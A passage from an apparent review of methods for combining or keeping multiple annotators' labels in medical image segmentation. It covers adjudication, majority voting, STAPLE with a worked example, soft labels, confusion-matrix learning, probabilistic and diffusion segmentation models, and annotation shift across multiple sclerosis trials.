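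These mistakes are good evidence for the one-truth view. Other disagreements were about definitions, because the specialists started with different ideas of where one grade ends and the next begins. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the official scale leaves grey areas, which the panel dealt with by agreeing on more precise definitions. A different panel could agree on different definitions, and both would report full consensus. The figures probably also overstate the specialists' accuracy relative to the ophthalmologists', because the specialists' own discussion set the correct answers.

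Later work suggests that adjudicated grades are fairly repeatable. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels adjudicated through an online tool instead of meeting in person. Two of the panels also used a rubric of specific features, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. The four panels' grades agreed with those from the original procedure at kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, weighted to penalise large gaps between grades more than small ones. This close agreement makes it less likely that the consensus merely reflects whoever argued hardest. However, all the panels graded from photographs, so they could still share any mistake that comes from relying on photographs.

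### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene estimator

Where discussion is impractical, researchers combine labels by calculation, called label fusion. In a majority vote, a voxel counts as tumour if more than half of the readers marked it. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896.

Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, set out the weaknesses of voting. An even number of readers can tie. Voting decides each voxel separately, so the combined outline can have ragged edges or stray voxels. A careless reader counts as much as a careful one.

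Giving better readers more weight seems to require knowing the right answers, since otherwise nobody can tell who the better readers are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records in which several observers assign each patient to a category. Each observer k has a table of error rates:

θₖ(d, t) = probability that observer k records category d when the true category is t

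A doctor who often calls moderate disease mild would have a high value of θ(mild, moderate). The calculation begins with a guess at these tables and alternates two steps:

1. From the current error rates and the frequency of each category, work out the probability of each true category for every patient.
2. Treat those probabilities as the answers, and recalculate each observer's error rates and the category frequencies from them.

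This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure". No round makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but the algorithm can still stop at a solution that is better than all nearby ones and worse than one further away.

### STAPLE

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied the same idea to segmentation. STAPLE takes several outlines of one image, drawn by people or software, and jointly estimates the probability that each voxel is truly tumour and how accurate each outline is.

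Each reader k has a sensitivity, pₖ, which is the probability of marking a voxel that is truly tumour, and a specificity, qₖ, which is the probability of leaving a voxel unmarked when it is truly background. The prior, w, is the probability that a voxel is tumour before anyone looks at the labels. A common choice for w is the average share of the image that the readers marked.

**Starting values.** The software gives every reader the same high sensitivity and specificity, such as 0.99.

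**E-step.** For each voxel n, it calculates how probable the readers' marks would be if the voxel were tumour (a) and if it were background (b), each multiplied by the prior:

a = w × (product of pₖ over readers who marked n) × (product of 1 − pₖ over readers who did not)

b = (1 − w) × (product of 1 − qₖ over readers who marked n) × (product of qₖ over readers who did not)

The probability that the voxel is tumour is then:

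uₙ = a / (a + b)

**M-step.** It re-estimates each reader's performance, treating uₙ as a partial answer:

pₖ = (sum of uₙ over the voxels that reader k marked) / (sum of uₙ over all voxels)

qₖ = (sum of 1 − uₙ over the voxels that reader k left unmarked) / (sum of 1 − uₙ over all voxels)

The two steps alternate until the values stop changing. Voxels with uₙ of at least 0.5 then form the consensus outline, unless the researcher picks another cut-off.

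### One voxel worked through

Suppose the prior probability of tumour is 0.3. Reader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, so they miss a lot of tumour but rarely mark healthy tissue. Only A marks the voxel.

a = 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0456

b = 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.02835

u = 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.02835) = 0.62

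Annotator A marked the voxel as tumour, but B and C did not, so a majority vote would label it background. STAPLE labels it tumour because A marks only 5% of background voxels, which makes A's mark strong evidence of tumour. B and C each miss 40% of tumour voxels, so their leaving it unmarked is only weak evidence of background.

Taking logarithms shows each reader's weight as a number of votes. The log-odds of tumour are the sum of −0.85 from the prior, +2.94 from A's mark, and −0.81 from each of B and C, which comes to +0.48. That corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The other combinations work in the same way:

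| Who marks the voxel | Majority vote | STAPLE probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | background | 0.004 |
| B only | background | 0.06 |
| A only | background | 0.62 |
| B and C | tumour | 0.45 |
| A and B | tumour | 0.96 |
| All three | tumour | 0.997 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the consensus in this example is A's outline. B and C affect only the confidence assigned to it.

In the next M-step, this voxel adds 0.62 to the tumour total for all three readers, but it counts as detected tumour only for A. A's estimated sensitivity therefore tends to rise, while B's and C's tend to fall. A can be rated highly in the first place only if B and C usually miss different voxels, so that at least one of them agrees with A on most voxels.

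### Whether STAPLE does better than voting

The probability for the voxel in the worked example depends on the prior. It would be 0.79 with a prior of 0.5, and 0.29 with a prior of 0.1. The prior often depends on how much background the image includes, which is usually an arbitrary choice about how tightly to crop the scan.

Suppose the crop held ten times as much background, and the readers marked nothing in the added part. The false marks' share of the background would fall to a tenth of what it was, so A's specificity would rise to 0.995 and B's and C's to 0.99. The prior would fall to 0.041. A voxel marked by B and C but not by A would have its probability of being tumour rise from 0.45 to 0.89, so its label would change from background to tumour although nobody had changed an outline. Hamzaoui and colleagues prove more generally that if the prior stays fixed while the background grows,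 the consensus approaches the union of all the outlines. They suggest that researchers report the size of the region on which they ran STAPLE. They also propose an alternative that doesn't depend on background size, which chooses the outline with the smallest total squared distance from the readers' outlines.

He tested STAPLE on simulated ellipses whose true outlines were known. With three simulated readers, STAPLE's output was exactly the union of their outlines. With ten, it almost matched the set of voxels that at least four had marked, with a Dice score of 0.997. In these simulations, then, STAPLE mostly acted like a vote that required less than a majority. The result with ten readers agrees with a 2014 proof by Koen Van Leemput and Mert Sabuncu that STAPLE behaves like a vote with a fixed threshold when there are many readers.

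The gap between STAPLE and a majority vote was widest for small structures. The table gives mean Dice scores against the true outline, with five simulated readers.

| Structure's share of the image | Majority vote | STAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 9.3% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 4.9% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 |

He blames a feedback loop in which STAPLE comes to treat everything as background. The scores would fit the opposite fault at least as well, with STAPLE accepting almost any reader's mark. The simulated readers mislabelled background voxels at random across the image, so this would fill the background with specks. Real readers seldom make such scattered errors, so the drop is probably smaller on real tumours. Even so, a majority vote looks like the safer default for the many metastases that take up far less than 5% of a scan.

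STAPLE's result can also depend on its starting values. According to He, Van Leemput and Sabuncu, STAPLE missed the best available solution in 55% of cases when it combined five segmentations of brain MRI. In their simulations with five readers, the best and worst of 20 runs differed by 0.54 in Dice. The runs used different priors, however, so some of that spread may reflect the prior rather than a failed search.

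STAPLE does sometimes outperform majority voting. In *Performance enhancement method by using the probabilistic estimation for kidney tumor segmentation*, it combined the outputs of five AI models and reached a mean Dice of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for majority voting. Because the outlines came from models, the result may not apply to a panel of radiologists.

The simplest way to reduce these problems is to run the calculation only on voxels where readers disagree, which removes most of the background. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection* reports that this significantly improved STAPLE's results and made all the fusion methods faster. Researchers also need to report the cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. Either value would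 have excluded the voxel in the worked example from the tumour.

Standard STAPLE and voting are also limited because they ignore the image and use only the labels. A neural network trained on both scored 0.999 on simulated ellipses, where a majority vote scored 0.84. But the network learned from the true outlines, which nobody has for a real tumour.

### Errors that voxels or readers share

STAPLE treats every voxel as independent evidence, so if a reader draws an edge 2 mm too wide, it counts thousands of neighbouring errors as separate mistakes even though they have one cause. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that segmentation errors cluster along boundaries because people draw with brushes, and that a reader's outlines are often consistently too wide or too narrow. Readers may also be good at some parts of an image and poor at others.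 In a simulation by He of six readers, three reliable on the left half of the image and three on the right, a majority vote scored 0.79 and STAPLE 0.50.

Warfield and colleagues partly addressed this in the original method with a constraint that makes neighbouring voxels tend to share a label, but the most widely used software leaves it out, according to Hamzaoui and colleagues. The constraint smooths the consensus but does not correct a reader who always draws too wide.

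Mistakes that several readers share do more damage. If B and C trained under the same colleague and always give the same answer, their two labels carry only one reader's worth of information. Where both mark a voxel and A does not, STAPLE gives a probability of 0.45, whereas counting their shared opinion once would give 0.12.

STAPLE can even give a correct reader the lowest rating when the other readers share a wrong rule. In a hypothetical image of 10,000 voxels, 1,000 are solid tumour, 1,000 are swelling and 8,000 are healthy tissue. All three readers mark the solid tumour, and two of them also mark the swelling. Every reader starts at 0.9 for sensitivity and specificity, and the prior stays at 0.3. After the first E-step, each swelling voxel has a probability of 0.79. The M-step then cuts the third reader's estimated sensitivity from 0.9 to about 0.56, and in the second round the probability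 for swelling rises above 0.99. If the protocol excludes swelling, STAPLE has rated the only reader who followed it as the worst.

A majority vote makes the same mistake, though it doesn't attach a misleading score to the dissenter. The usual reply is that fusion should come after a shared protocol and adjudication. Once readers agree on whether to include swelling, their remaining errors are mostly random, and fusion handles those well. A project can also recruit readers from different hospitals, or estimate performance for whole sites instead of individual readers, as *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. Yao and colleagues argue that a consistent bias can't be removed without some trusted labels for comparison. In their experiments, one carefully labelled image was enough to estimate the bias,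 but they assumed that all the noisy labels shared it, which labels from several hospitals often would not.

### Minority readings

A consensus label does not record a reading that only one expert supported, even if that reading was reasonable. Three readers may give three defensible answers when an edge is blurred or a grade is borderline.

Supporters of a single label can point out that their methods do not always follow the majority. Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 retinal photographs, and STAPLE can produce the label a single strong reader gave, against the majority, as in the worked voxel example. STAPLE also produces probabilities, so a doubtful voxel need not be recorded as a plain yes or no.

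The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a STAPLE probability of 0.62 means that the voxel is probably tumour if the model's assumptions hold, not that 62% of competent readers would mark it. In the swelling example, one reader in three left the tissue out, but STAPLE put the probability of tumour above 0.99. The more evidence the labels provide under the model's assumptions, the closer its probabilities move to 0 or 1, so the map can look certain where experts are split.

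The argument for adjudication is stronger for some tasks than others. If a reader has missed a microaneurysm, a colleague can point to it and the reader will usually concede. When readers disagree about where a faint glioma ends, they have no comparable evidence to point to, and seniority or fatigue may decide the label. Consensus labels in current use differ in quality for similar reasons. Bujotzek and colleagues used majority votes as the clean labels for three of their datasets, STAPLE for two, and expert labels for the sixth. Readers agreed closely on the retinal photographs and the tumours in mice, but less on the lung nodules of LIDC-IDRI, particularly on their boundaries.

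### The cost of each case

Fusion needs at least three readers, because when two disagree, the labels alone don't show which is wrong. The BRATS readers took about an hour per patient. At that rate, three readers would need a combined 3,000 hours to outline 1,000 patients, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, not counting adjudication.

Adjudication is usually limited to a small part of the data. Krause and colleagues had about 1.67 million training images and judged that regrading them all with American ophthalmologists would be far too expensive. They trained on the existing grades and adjudicated only 3,737 images, which they used to choose the model's settings. For detecting moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. This measure is 1 for a model that ranks every diseased image above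 every healthy one. They credit the adjudicated images with part of the improvement. Sharper input images alone raised the earlier model to 0.960. The rest of the gain followed several simultaneous changes, including more training data and a different network, and the study did not separate their effects from that of the adjudicated images.

Instructions take even less work, since a project writes them once for all readers. For a new multi-hospital dataset, the evidence favours agreeing on the labelling rules first, with example images of difficult cases, and using adjudication only for the test set and for images on which readers still disagree.

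## The case for keeping every reader's label

Readers still label some cases differently after they agree on the rules and correct their slips. People who want to keep every reader's label treat this remaining disagreement as information about the case. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lesion that is clearly visible on a CT scan, although the scan doesn't show whether it is cancer. If two of four competent radiologists outline such a lesion and two leave it blank, an even split is the most accurate description of what the scan supports, and a fused label would hide it.

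This view and the single-label view both allow that a tumour has a real edge that the scan may not show. They differ on whether a model should report its best guess at that edge or the range of edges that the image supports. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026) favour reporting the range and call the idea of one definitive answer "untenable".

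### Soft labels

A soft label gives each voxel the share of readers who marked it, so a voxel that three of four readers marked gets 0.75. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (Lemay, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compared soft labels with STAPLE consensus labels and with random sampling, in which the software picks one reader's label each time it trains on an image. The study used spinal cord scans from 40 people, each labelled by four readers, and brain scans from 15 people with multiple sclerosis, each labelled by seven.

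They also compared two training methods. The conventional method rounds every label to 0 or 1 and uses a Dice-based error measure. SoftSeg leaves labels unrounded and uses an error measure and output layer that allow values between 0 and 1.

The training method mattered more than the way of combining labels. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9. Conventionally trained models were off by an average of 16.2 percentage points on the spinal cord and 20.4 on the brain lesions, nearly always because they were overconfident. The SoftSeg models were off by 2.9 and 2.4 points.

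Within SoftSeg, averaged labels did worse than the other two kinds because the models trained on them overstated how much readers disagreed. The test scored calibration against the STAPLE consensus, which may explain part of this result. If STAPLE marks every voxel that three of four readers marked, a model that correctly outputs 0.75 there will be scored as underconfident. But Lemay and colleagues also compared the models' uncertainty directly with the disagreement among readers, and the models trained on averaged labels still overstated it slightly.

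Soft labels also don't record which pixels each reader marked together. Suppose four readers label a 100-pixel patch in each of two images. In the first, two readers mark the whole patch and two mark nothing. In the second, two mark the left half and two mark the right half. Every pixel in both patches gets a soft label of 0.5, although the readers disagree about whether the first patch contains a lesion and agree that the second contains a 50-pixel lesion.

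### Learning each reader's errors

Another approach keeps track of who drew each label. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, give each reader a confusion matrix, the same kind of error-rate table that Dawid and Skene estimated. They train it together with a network that predicts the true class from the image:

predicted label of reader r = A⁽ʳ⁾ × p(x)

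Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities for image x, and A⁽ʳ⁾ is reader r's confusion matrix. Suppose the network puts the probability of cancer at 0.9, and a reader says "cancer" for 70% of cancers and 5% of healthy images. The predicted probability that this reader says "cancer" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.635. Training compares this prediction with the label the reader gave, and adjusts both the network and the matrix.

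The labels alone don't determine how much to adjust each one, because a poor reader paired with a good network can fit them as well as a good reader paired with a poor network. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the trace of each reader's confusion matrix, which is the sum of the reader's probabilities of being correct. This makes the model attribute as much of the disagreement as possible to the readers.

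They prove that the penalty leads to the right matrices under certain conditions. If the model fits the labels perfectly, each true diagonal entry is a weighted average of one row of the estimated matrix. When the estimated diagonal entry is the largest in its row, the true entry can't exceed it, so the true matrices have the smallest possible trace. With two classes, this requires only that readers, on average, say "cancer" more often for true cancers than for healthy images. The method could therefore work in principle even where most readers mislabel healthy images.

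The proof assumes that a reader's errors depend only on the image's true class. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since most disagreement occurs on difficult images.

The method can learn from a single label per image because the network pools evidence from similar images. In a test on small everyday photographs, four simulated readers were right only 45% of the time. With one label per photograph, the method classified 77.7% correctly, compared with 36.0% for an ordinary network. On heart ultrasound images labelled by six sonographers and two non-experts, the estimated matrices separated the two groups. However, the researchers kept only images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed, which would have excluded many ambiguous ones.

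Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, extended the method to outlines. A second network produces a confusion matrix for every pixel, so the model can represent a reader who is reliable in the middle of a lesion and poor at its edge. They tested the model on multiple sclerosis scans with five simulated readers. With one label per image, the model reached a Dice score of 0.56, compared with 0.36 for a network trained on STAPLE's output and 0.27 for one trained directly on the labels. The simulated readers altered the correct outlines in set patterns, which are probably easier to learn than real readers' mistakes.

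These methods use every label but, like the single-label view, assume that each image has one true answer. Zhang and colleagues think that some of the variation in labels is inherent in the image and some is due to human error.

### Producing many plausible outlines

Kohl and colleagues' Probabilistic U-Net drops the assumption of one answer. It produces as many outlines of an image as the user wants, each of them complete. To draw one:

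1. A small network, called the prior net, takes the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of six numbers. These define a bell-shaped distribution over possible variants of the outline.
2. The software draws six numbers at random from that distribution. Together they are called the latent variable.
3. It copies each number across the whole image and attaches the copies to the U-Net's final features.
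4. A few last layers turn the combined features into an outline.

To produce another outline, the software repeats from step 2, which takes little computing because it reuses the U-Net's features. Each draw uses the same six numbers for every pixel, so one draw can give a full lesion and the next an empty image, whereas a soft label would give a grey patch of 0.5.

During training, another network, the posterior net, receives the image together with one reader's outline and finds the part of the six-number space that represents that outline. Training minimises:

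loss = cross-entropy(drawn outline, reader's outline) + β × KL(posterior, prior)

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets its weight. Over many images, this term trains the prior net, which receives only the image, to cover the variants that readers drew. Kohl and colleagues tested whether the variants also appear in the right proportions by randomly renaming some classes in street photographs, for example changing "sidewalk" to "sidewalk 2" with probability 8/17. The model reproduced the frequencies they had set.

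They also tested the model on LIDC-IDRI, a set of lung scans with four radiologists' outlines. The model matched the spread of those outlines better than four alternatives, including a group of separately trained U-Nets. They cropped each image around a spot that at least one radiologist had marked, so the model never had to search a whole lung for nodules. They acknowledge that this cropping makes the task less relevant to the clinic.

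### Scoring a set of outlines against a set of readers

Dice compares one outline with another, so Kohl and colleagues needed a different score. They used the generalised energy distance:

D² = 2 × E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

S and S′ are outlines drawn from the model, Y and Y′ are readers' outlines, and E is the average over random pairs. The distance d is 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Lower values are better, and 0 means the model's outlines match the readers'.

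If two of four radiologists outline a lesion identically and the other two leave the image blank, a model that always draws the lesion differs from a randomly chosen reader half the time and never differs from itself. Two independently chosen readers also differ half the time, counting two blank images as identical. The model's D² is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that draws the lesion half the time also differs from a reader half the time, but its own outputs differ from each other half the time, so its D² is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

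The middle term lowers D² when a model's outlines vary, even if they are all wrong. Suppose all the readers agree on one outline. One model always draws the same outline, which has an IoU of 0.5 with theirs, so its D² is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. Another draws random patches that never overlap the readers' outline or one another, and its D² is also 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the distance as inadequate for this reason.

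A matched IoU avoids the problem. It pairs the model's outlines with the readers' to maximise the total overlap, then averages the overlap across the pairs. It would give the two models 0.5 and 0. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) describes this score as more robust. Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues report a similar matched Dice score alongside the energy distance.

### Diffusion models and models of particular readers

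Later models vary outlines in finer detail. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) uses random numbers at several scales instead of adding them all at the end. On microscope images of nerve cells, this cut an error score for wrongly splitting or merging cells from 0.52 to 0.06.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the image, until an outline remains. Different starting noise gives different outlines. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) applies this method to three-dimensional scans, where each outline must also form a coherent shape across slices.

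Some recent models can produce either a range of outlines or one in a chosen reader's style. The second option may be useful because specialists have different aims. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DiffOSeg*, note that radiation oncologists may prefer wide margins that cover the whole tumour, while surgeons want tight ones that spare healthy tissue. They train a diffusion model in two stages. In the first, they combine the labels of randomly chosen groups of readers, so the model learns the range of opinion. In the second, they also give the model a code for the reader whose label it should reproduce.

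*Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses two latent variables, one for readers' preferences and one for ambiguity in the image. Sampling both gives a range of segmentations, and fixing the reader gives that reader's version.

Imitating a particular reader only makes sense if readers differ in consistent ways. Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues found evidence that they do in NPC-170, a set of MRI scans of 170 patients with cancer of the upper throat, each outlined by the same four oncologists. They trained a separate U-Net on each oncologist's labels and scored it against all four sets of labels. The table shows the Dice scores, and its last row is their own model, which produces a version of the outline for each reader.

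| Model | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on reader 1 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| U-Net trained on reader 2 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| U-Net trained on reader 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| U-Net trained on reader 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| One model with a version for each reader | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Each reader's own U-Net matched that reader better than the other three U-Nets did, by 0.02 to 0.07. This suggests the oncologists differed by more than random slips, since random slips alone shouldn't have made it matter whose labels a network learned from. The single model did about as well as the four separate networks, so a project doesn't need to train one network per reader.

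Results for particular readers mean much less on LIDC-IDRI, because twelve radiologists shared the work and the four outlines of one nodule may come from different people than the four outlines of the next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues ranked the four regions on each image and treated each rank as an "expert". If they ranked by size, which seems likely, a model that imitates "expert 1" has learned to draw consistently large or consistently small outlines, rather than to draw like any actual radiologist.

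### Disagreement about skin lesions

If disagreement reflects something about the disease, it should be related to the diagnosis. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* with their IMA++ dataset. They used 2,394 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. Fifteen annotators contributed 5,111 outlines in total, with two to five per image.

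Mean Dice between annotators was 0.753 for malignant lesions and 0.791 for benign ones. The difference was statistically significant and fits the fact that malignant lesions often have irregular borders. But it is small next to the standard deviations, which were above 0.2 in both groups, so poor agreement on one lesion is weak evidence of cancer. Outlines made with the same drawing software also agreed more closely, so part of the difference could come from the software if malignant lesions were more often outlined with two different tools.

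A network could also predict from the image alone how closely annotators would agree. The best of 13 networks had a mean absolute error of 0.108 on the Dice scale. Its mean squared error was 0.026, while the agreement scores had a variance of about 0.047, so it explained a little under half of the variation. Most of the rest may depend on who drew the outlines or which tool they used.

The researchers then trained networks to predict the diagnosis and the level of agreement together, giving the diagnosis 90% of the weight. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose by 4.2% on average over three networks and five datasets. The gain varied, with one network improving from 0.744 to 0.752 on one dataset and another from 0.654 to 0.792 on a different dataset. Four of the five datasets had no agreement scores, so the networks learned to predict agreement from IMA++ before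 the researchers adapted them to the others. Merging each image's outlines into a single label beforehand would have removed the information about agreement behind this gain.

### The cost of several labels per image

Few projects can pay for several outlines of every image. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) describes its collection as the largest public set of skin lesion outlines, but only 16% of the 14,967 images in the full collection have more than one outline.

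Confusion-matrix methods can learn from one label per image if the dataset records who made each label. A project with a budget for 4,000 outlines could therefore label 4,000 images once instead of 1,000 images four times. But the evidence for this approach comes mostly from simulated readers, and the methods assume one true answer. A model meant to show the range of opinion probably needs at least some images with several labels, because outlines of different images can't show whether the readers would have disagreed about any one of them.

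### Ambiguity and carelessness

Disagreement among a few readers reflects both real ambiguity and mistakes. A tired reader who overlooks a lesion leaves it unmarked, as does one who judges it harmless. A few readers also give a poor estimate of how experts in general would label an image. If half of all radiologists would mark a certain nodule, four chosen at random would still all agree one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴).

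In IMA++, annotators' outlines of one malignant lesion did not overlap at all, but the network predicted an agreement of 0.635. Abhishek and colleagues, who support keeping every label, attribute the gap to label noise. They are probably right, but this means they too treat some disagreement as error.

Having readers review the images a second time removes some careless errors. Kohl and colleagues used the second-round LIDC-IDRI outlines, so their model learned from the disagreement that remained after readers had reviewed their colleagues' marks. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues suggest using a small set of carefully checked labels, or information such as readers' years of experience, to separate error from ambiguity. Liu and colleagues' model uses two latent variables to separate preference from ambiguity, but neither represents carelessness, so the model has to treat a careless error as one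 or the other.

### When treatment needs one outline

Radiotherapy has to follow a single outline. Kohl and colleagues argue that a model can still offer several, because a doctor with more information can choose between them, or the differences can prompt another test before anyone commits to a plan.

Dushatskiy, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality of multiple automatically produced segmentation variants of the prostate*, tested a network that offers a choice of two prostate outlines, each learned from a different part of the training data. Three radiation oncologists graded the outlines for 13 patients without knowing how they were produced. They judged that 51% of slices needed no correction, compared with 42% for an ordinary network that drafts one outline.

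The comparison favours the new method because the researchers counted the better of its two grades for each slice, and two drafts have a better chance of a good grade than one, even if neither is better on average. Manual outlines still did best, with 69% of slices needing no correction. The more persuasive evidence is that the oncologists often preferred different drafts. One draft was on average 16% larger than the manual outline and the other 8% smaller, so a single compromise would have suited some oncologists less well. The study did not examine whether the choice of draft would change the radiation plan.

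Disagreement between readers can also help build a single outline. In *Turning Noise into Signal*, Umeh, Pytlarz and colleagues profiled how each reader's outlines of brain metastases differed from a STAPLE consensus, then gave each outline more weight where it was strong. Their consensus reached a mean Dice of 0.90, against 0.88 for STAPLE alone. This method keeps the individual labels for longer but still ends with one outline, as the single-label view recommends.

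### Few datasets and few readers

Much of this research relies on the same data. DiffOSeg and the models by Liu and colleagues and by Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues were all tested on LIDC-IDRI and NPC-170, and the NPC-170 test set has only 50 patients. Published scores are hard to compare even on shared data. For the Probabilistic U-Net on NPC-170, with 30 outlines per image, Zhang, Luo and colleagues list an energy distance of 0.447, while Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues list 0.354. That gap is larger than many of the improvements reported for newer models.

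More datasets are available, including the six that Bujotzek and colleagues used. IMA++ adds skin lesions and is closer to ordinary practice, because different annotators labelled different images. But more than three-quarters of its outlines come from six of its 16 annotators.

Current models can also imitate only the readers whose labels they were trained on. Zhang, Luo and colleagues leave adapting to new readers for future work. If a hospital contributed no labels, a model can offer its doctors a range of other readers' outlines, but that range may not include how the hospital's own doctors would outline the tumour.

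## The case for treating each hospital's labelling habits as a measurable effect

Most medical images come with only one label, so nobody can compare readers on them or keep every reader's version. Researchers who treat labelling habits as a measurable effect compare datasets instead. They argue that much of the disagreement depends on which hospital the data came from. For example, one hospital's labels might consistently include the faint rim of a lesion, while another's leave it out. A model can estimate a consistent difference like this and allow for it, even if no two hospitals have labelled the same scan.

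*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term annotation shift for a difference in labelling habits between the hospital that supplied the training data and the hospital that uses the model. This difference changes P(Y | X), the probability of label Y given image X. Acquisition shift is a separate problem, in which scanners or their settings differ. Matching the brightness of scans from two hospitals can reduce acquisition shift but does nothing about annotation shift.

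A model may do badly at a new hospital partly because the labels there were made differently. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) cautions against blaming scanners alone for the drop in scores on unfamiliar datasets, because its four datasets differed in the number of raters, the drawing tools and the labelling protocols.

People who accept this view disagree about what to do next. Some want a model to reproduce each site's labelling style on request, while others want to remove the styles and recover the underlying lesion.

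### Six multiple sclerosis trials

In *Rethinking Generalization*, Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022) argue for reproducing labelling styles. They used MRI scans of 390 patients from each of six clinical trials in multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves scattered lesions in the brain. Software drafted one set of lesion outlines for each scan, and trained staff corrected it. Some staff worked on several trials and followed a similar protocol, but the trials ended at different times, so the drafts may have come from different versions of the software.

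Scanner differences probably explain little of what the researchers found. Each trial used about 80 scanners, and after identical processing, the trials' brightness distributions were nearly indistinguishable.

Their network is a modified nnU-Net with a different normalisation step. Each layer of such a network produces many maps of the scan, called channels, and each channel responds to some feature of the image. Instance normalisation subtracts a channel's mean for that scan and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In conditional instance normalisation, every dataset s has its own scale and shift:

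CIN(z) = γₛ × (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + βₛ

Here z is the channel's values, μ(z) and σ(z) are their mean and standard deviation, and γₛ and βₛ are the scale and shift. Training starts with γ = 1 and β = 0 for every dataset. Suppose a channel responds to the faint rim around a lesion, and its normalised value at some voxel is 1.5. The starting values leave it at 1.5. If training on one trial moves γ to 0.8 and β to −0.5, the value becomes 0.7, so later layers receive a weaker signal for the rim and may leave the rim out.

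Training adjusts γₛ and βₛ using only the scans from trial s, and the rest of the network using all the scans. A user can therefore run one scan through the network six times, with a different trial's values each time, and get six versions of the outline.

The table compares this network with others by Dice score. Relapsing-remitting, secondary progressive and primary progressive are types of multiple sclerosis, and there were two trials of each.

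| Test scans from | Trained on that trial | Trained on relapsing-remitting A | Trained on all six, source ignored | Trained on all six, conditioned on trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsing-remitting A | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| Relapsing-remitting B | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Secondary progressive A | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| Secondary progressive B | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
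| Primary progressive A | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| Primary progressive B | 0.742 | 0.646 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

The network trained on relapsing-remitting A scored 0.784 on its own trial and 0.646 on primary progressive B. Some of that drop happened because the primary progressive B scans were harder, since a network trained on that trial reached only 0.742 there. The remaining 0.10 or so comes from training on a different trial.

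The network trained on all six trials had six times as much training data as the single-trial networks, but it did worse than them on five of the six trials. Conditioning it on the trial made it slightly better than the single-trial networks on all six, by 0.002 to 0.010.

Nichyporuk and colleagues also ran the conditioned network on relapsing-remitting A scans with the wrong trial's scales and shifts. Dice fell from 0.787 to 0.694 with the values for primary progressive B. For every score, they used the probability cut-off that worked best on the trial being tested, so a poor cut-off can't explain these drops. A hospital without labels could not choose the cut-off this way and would probably score lower.

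### Styles that follow the software

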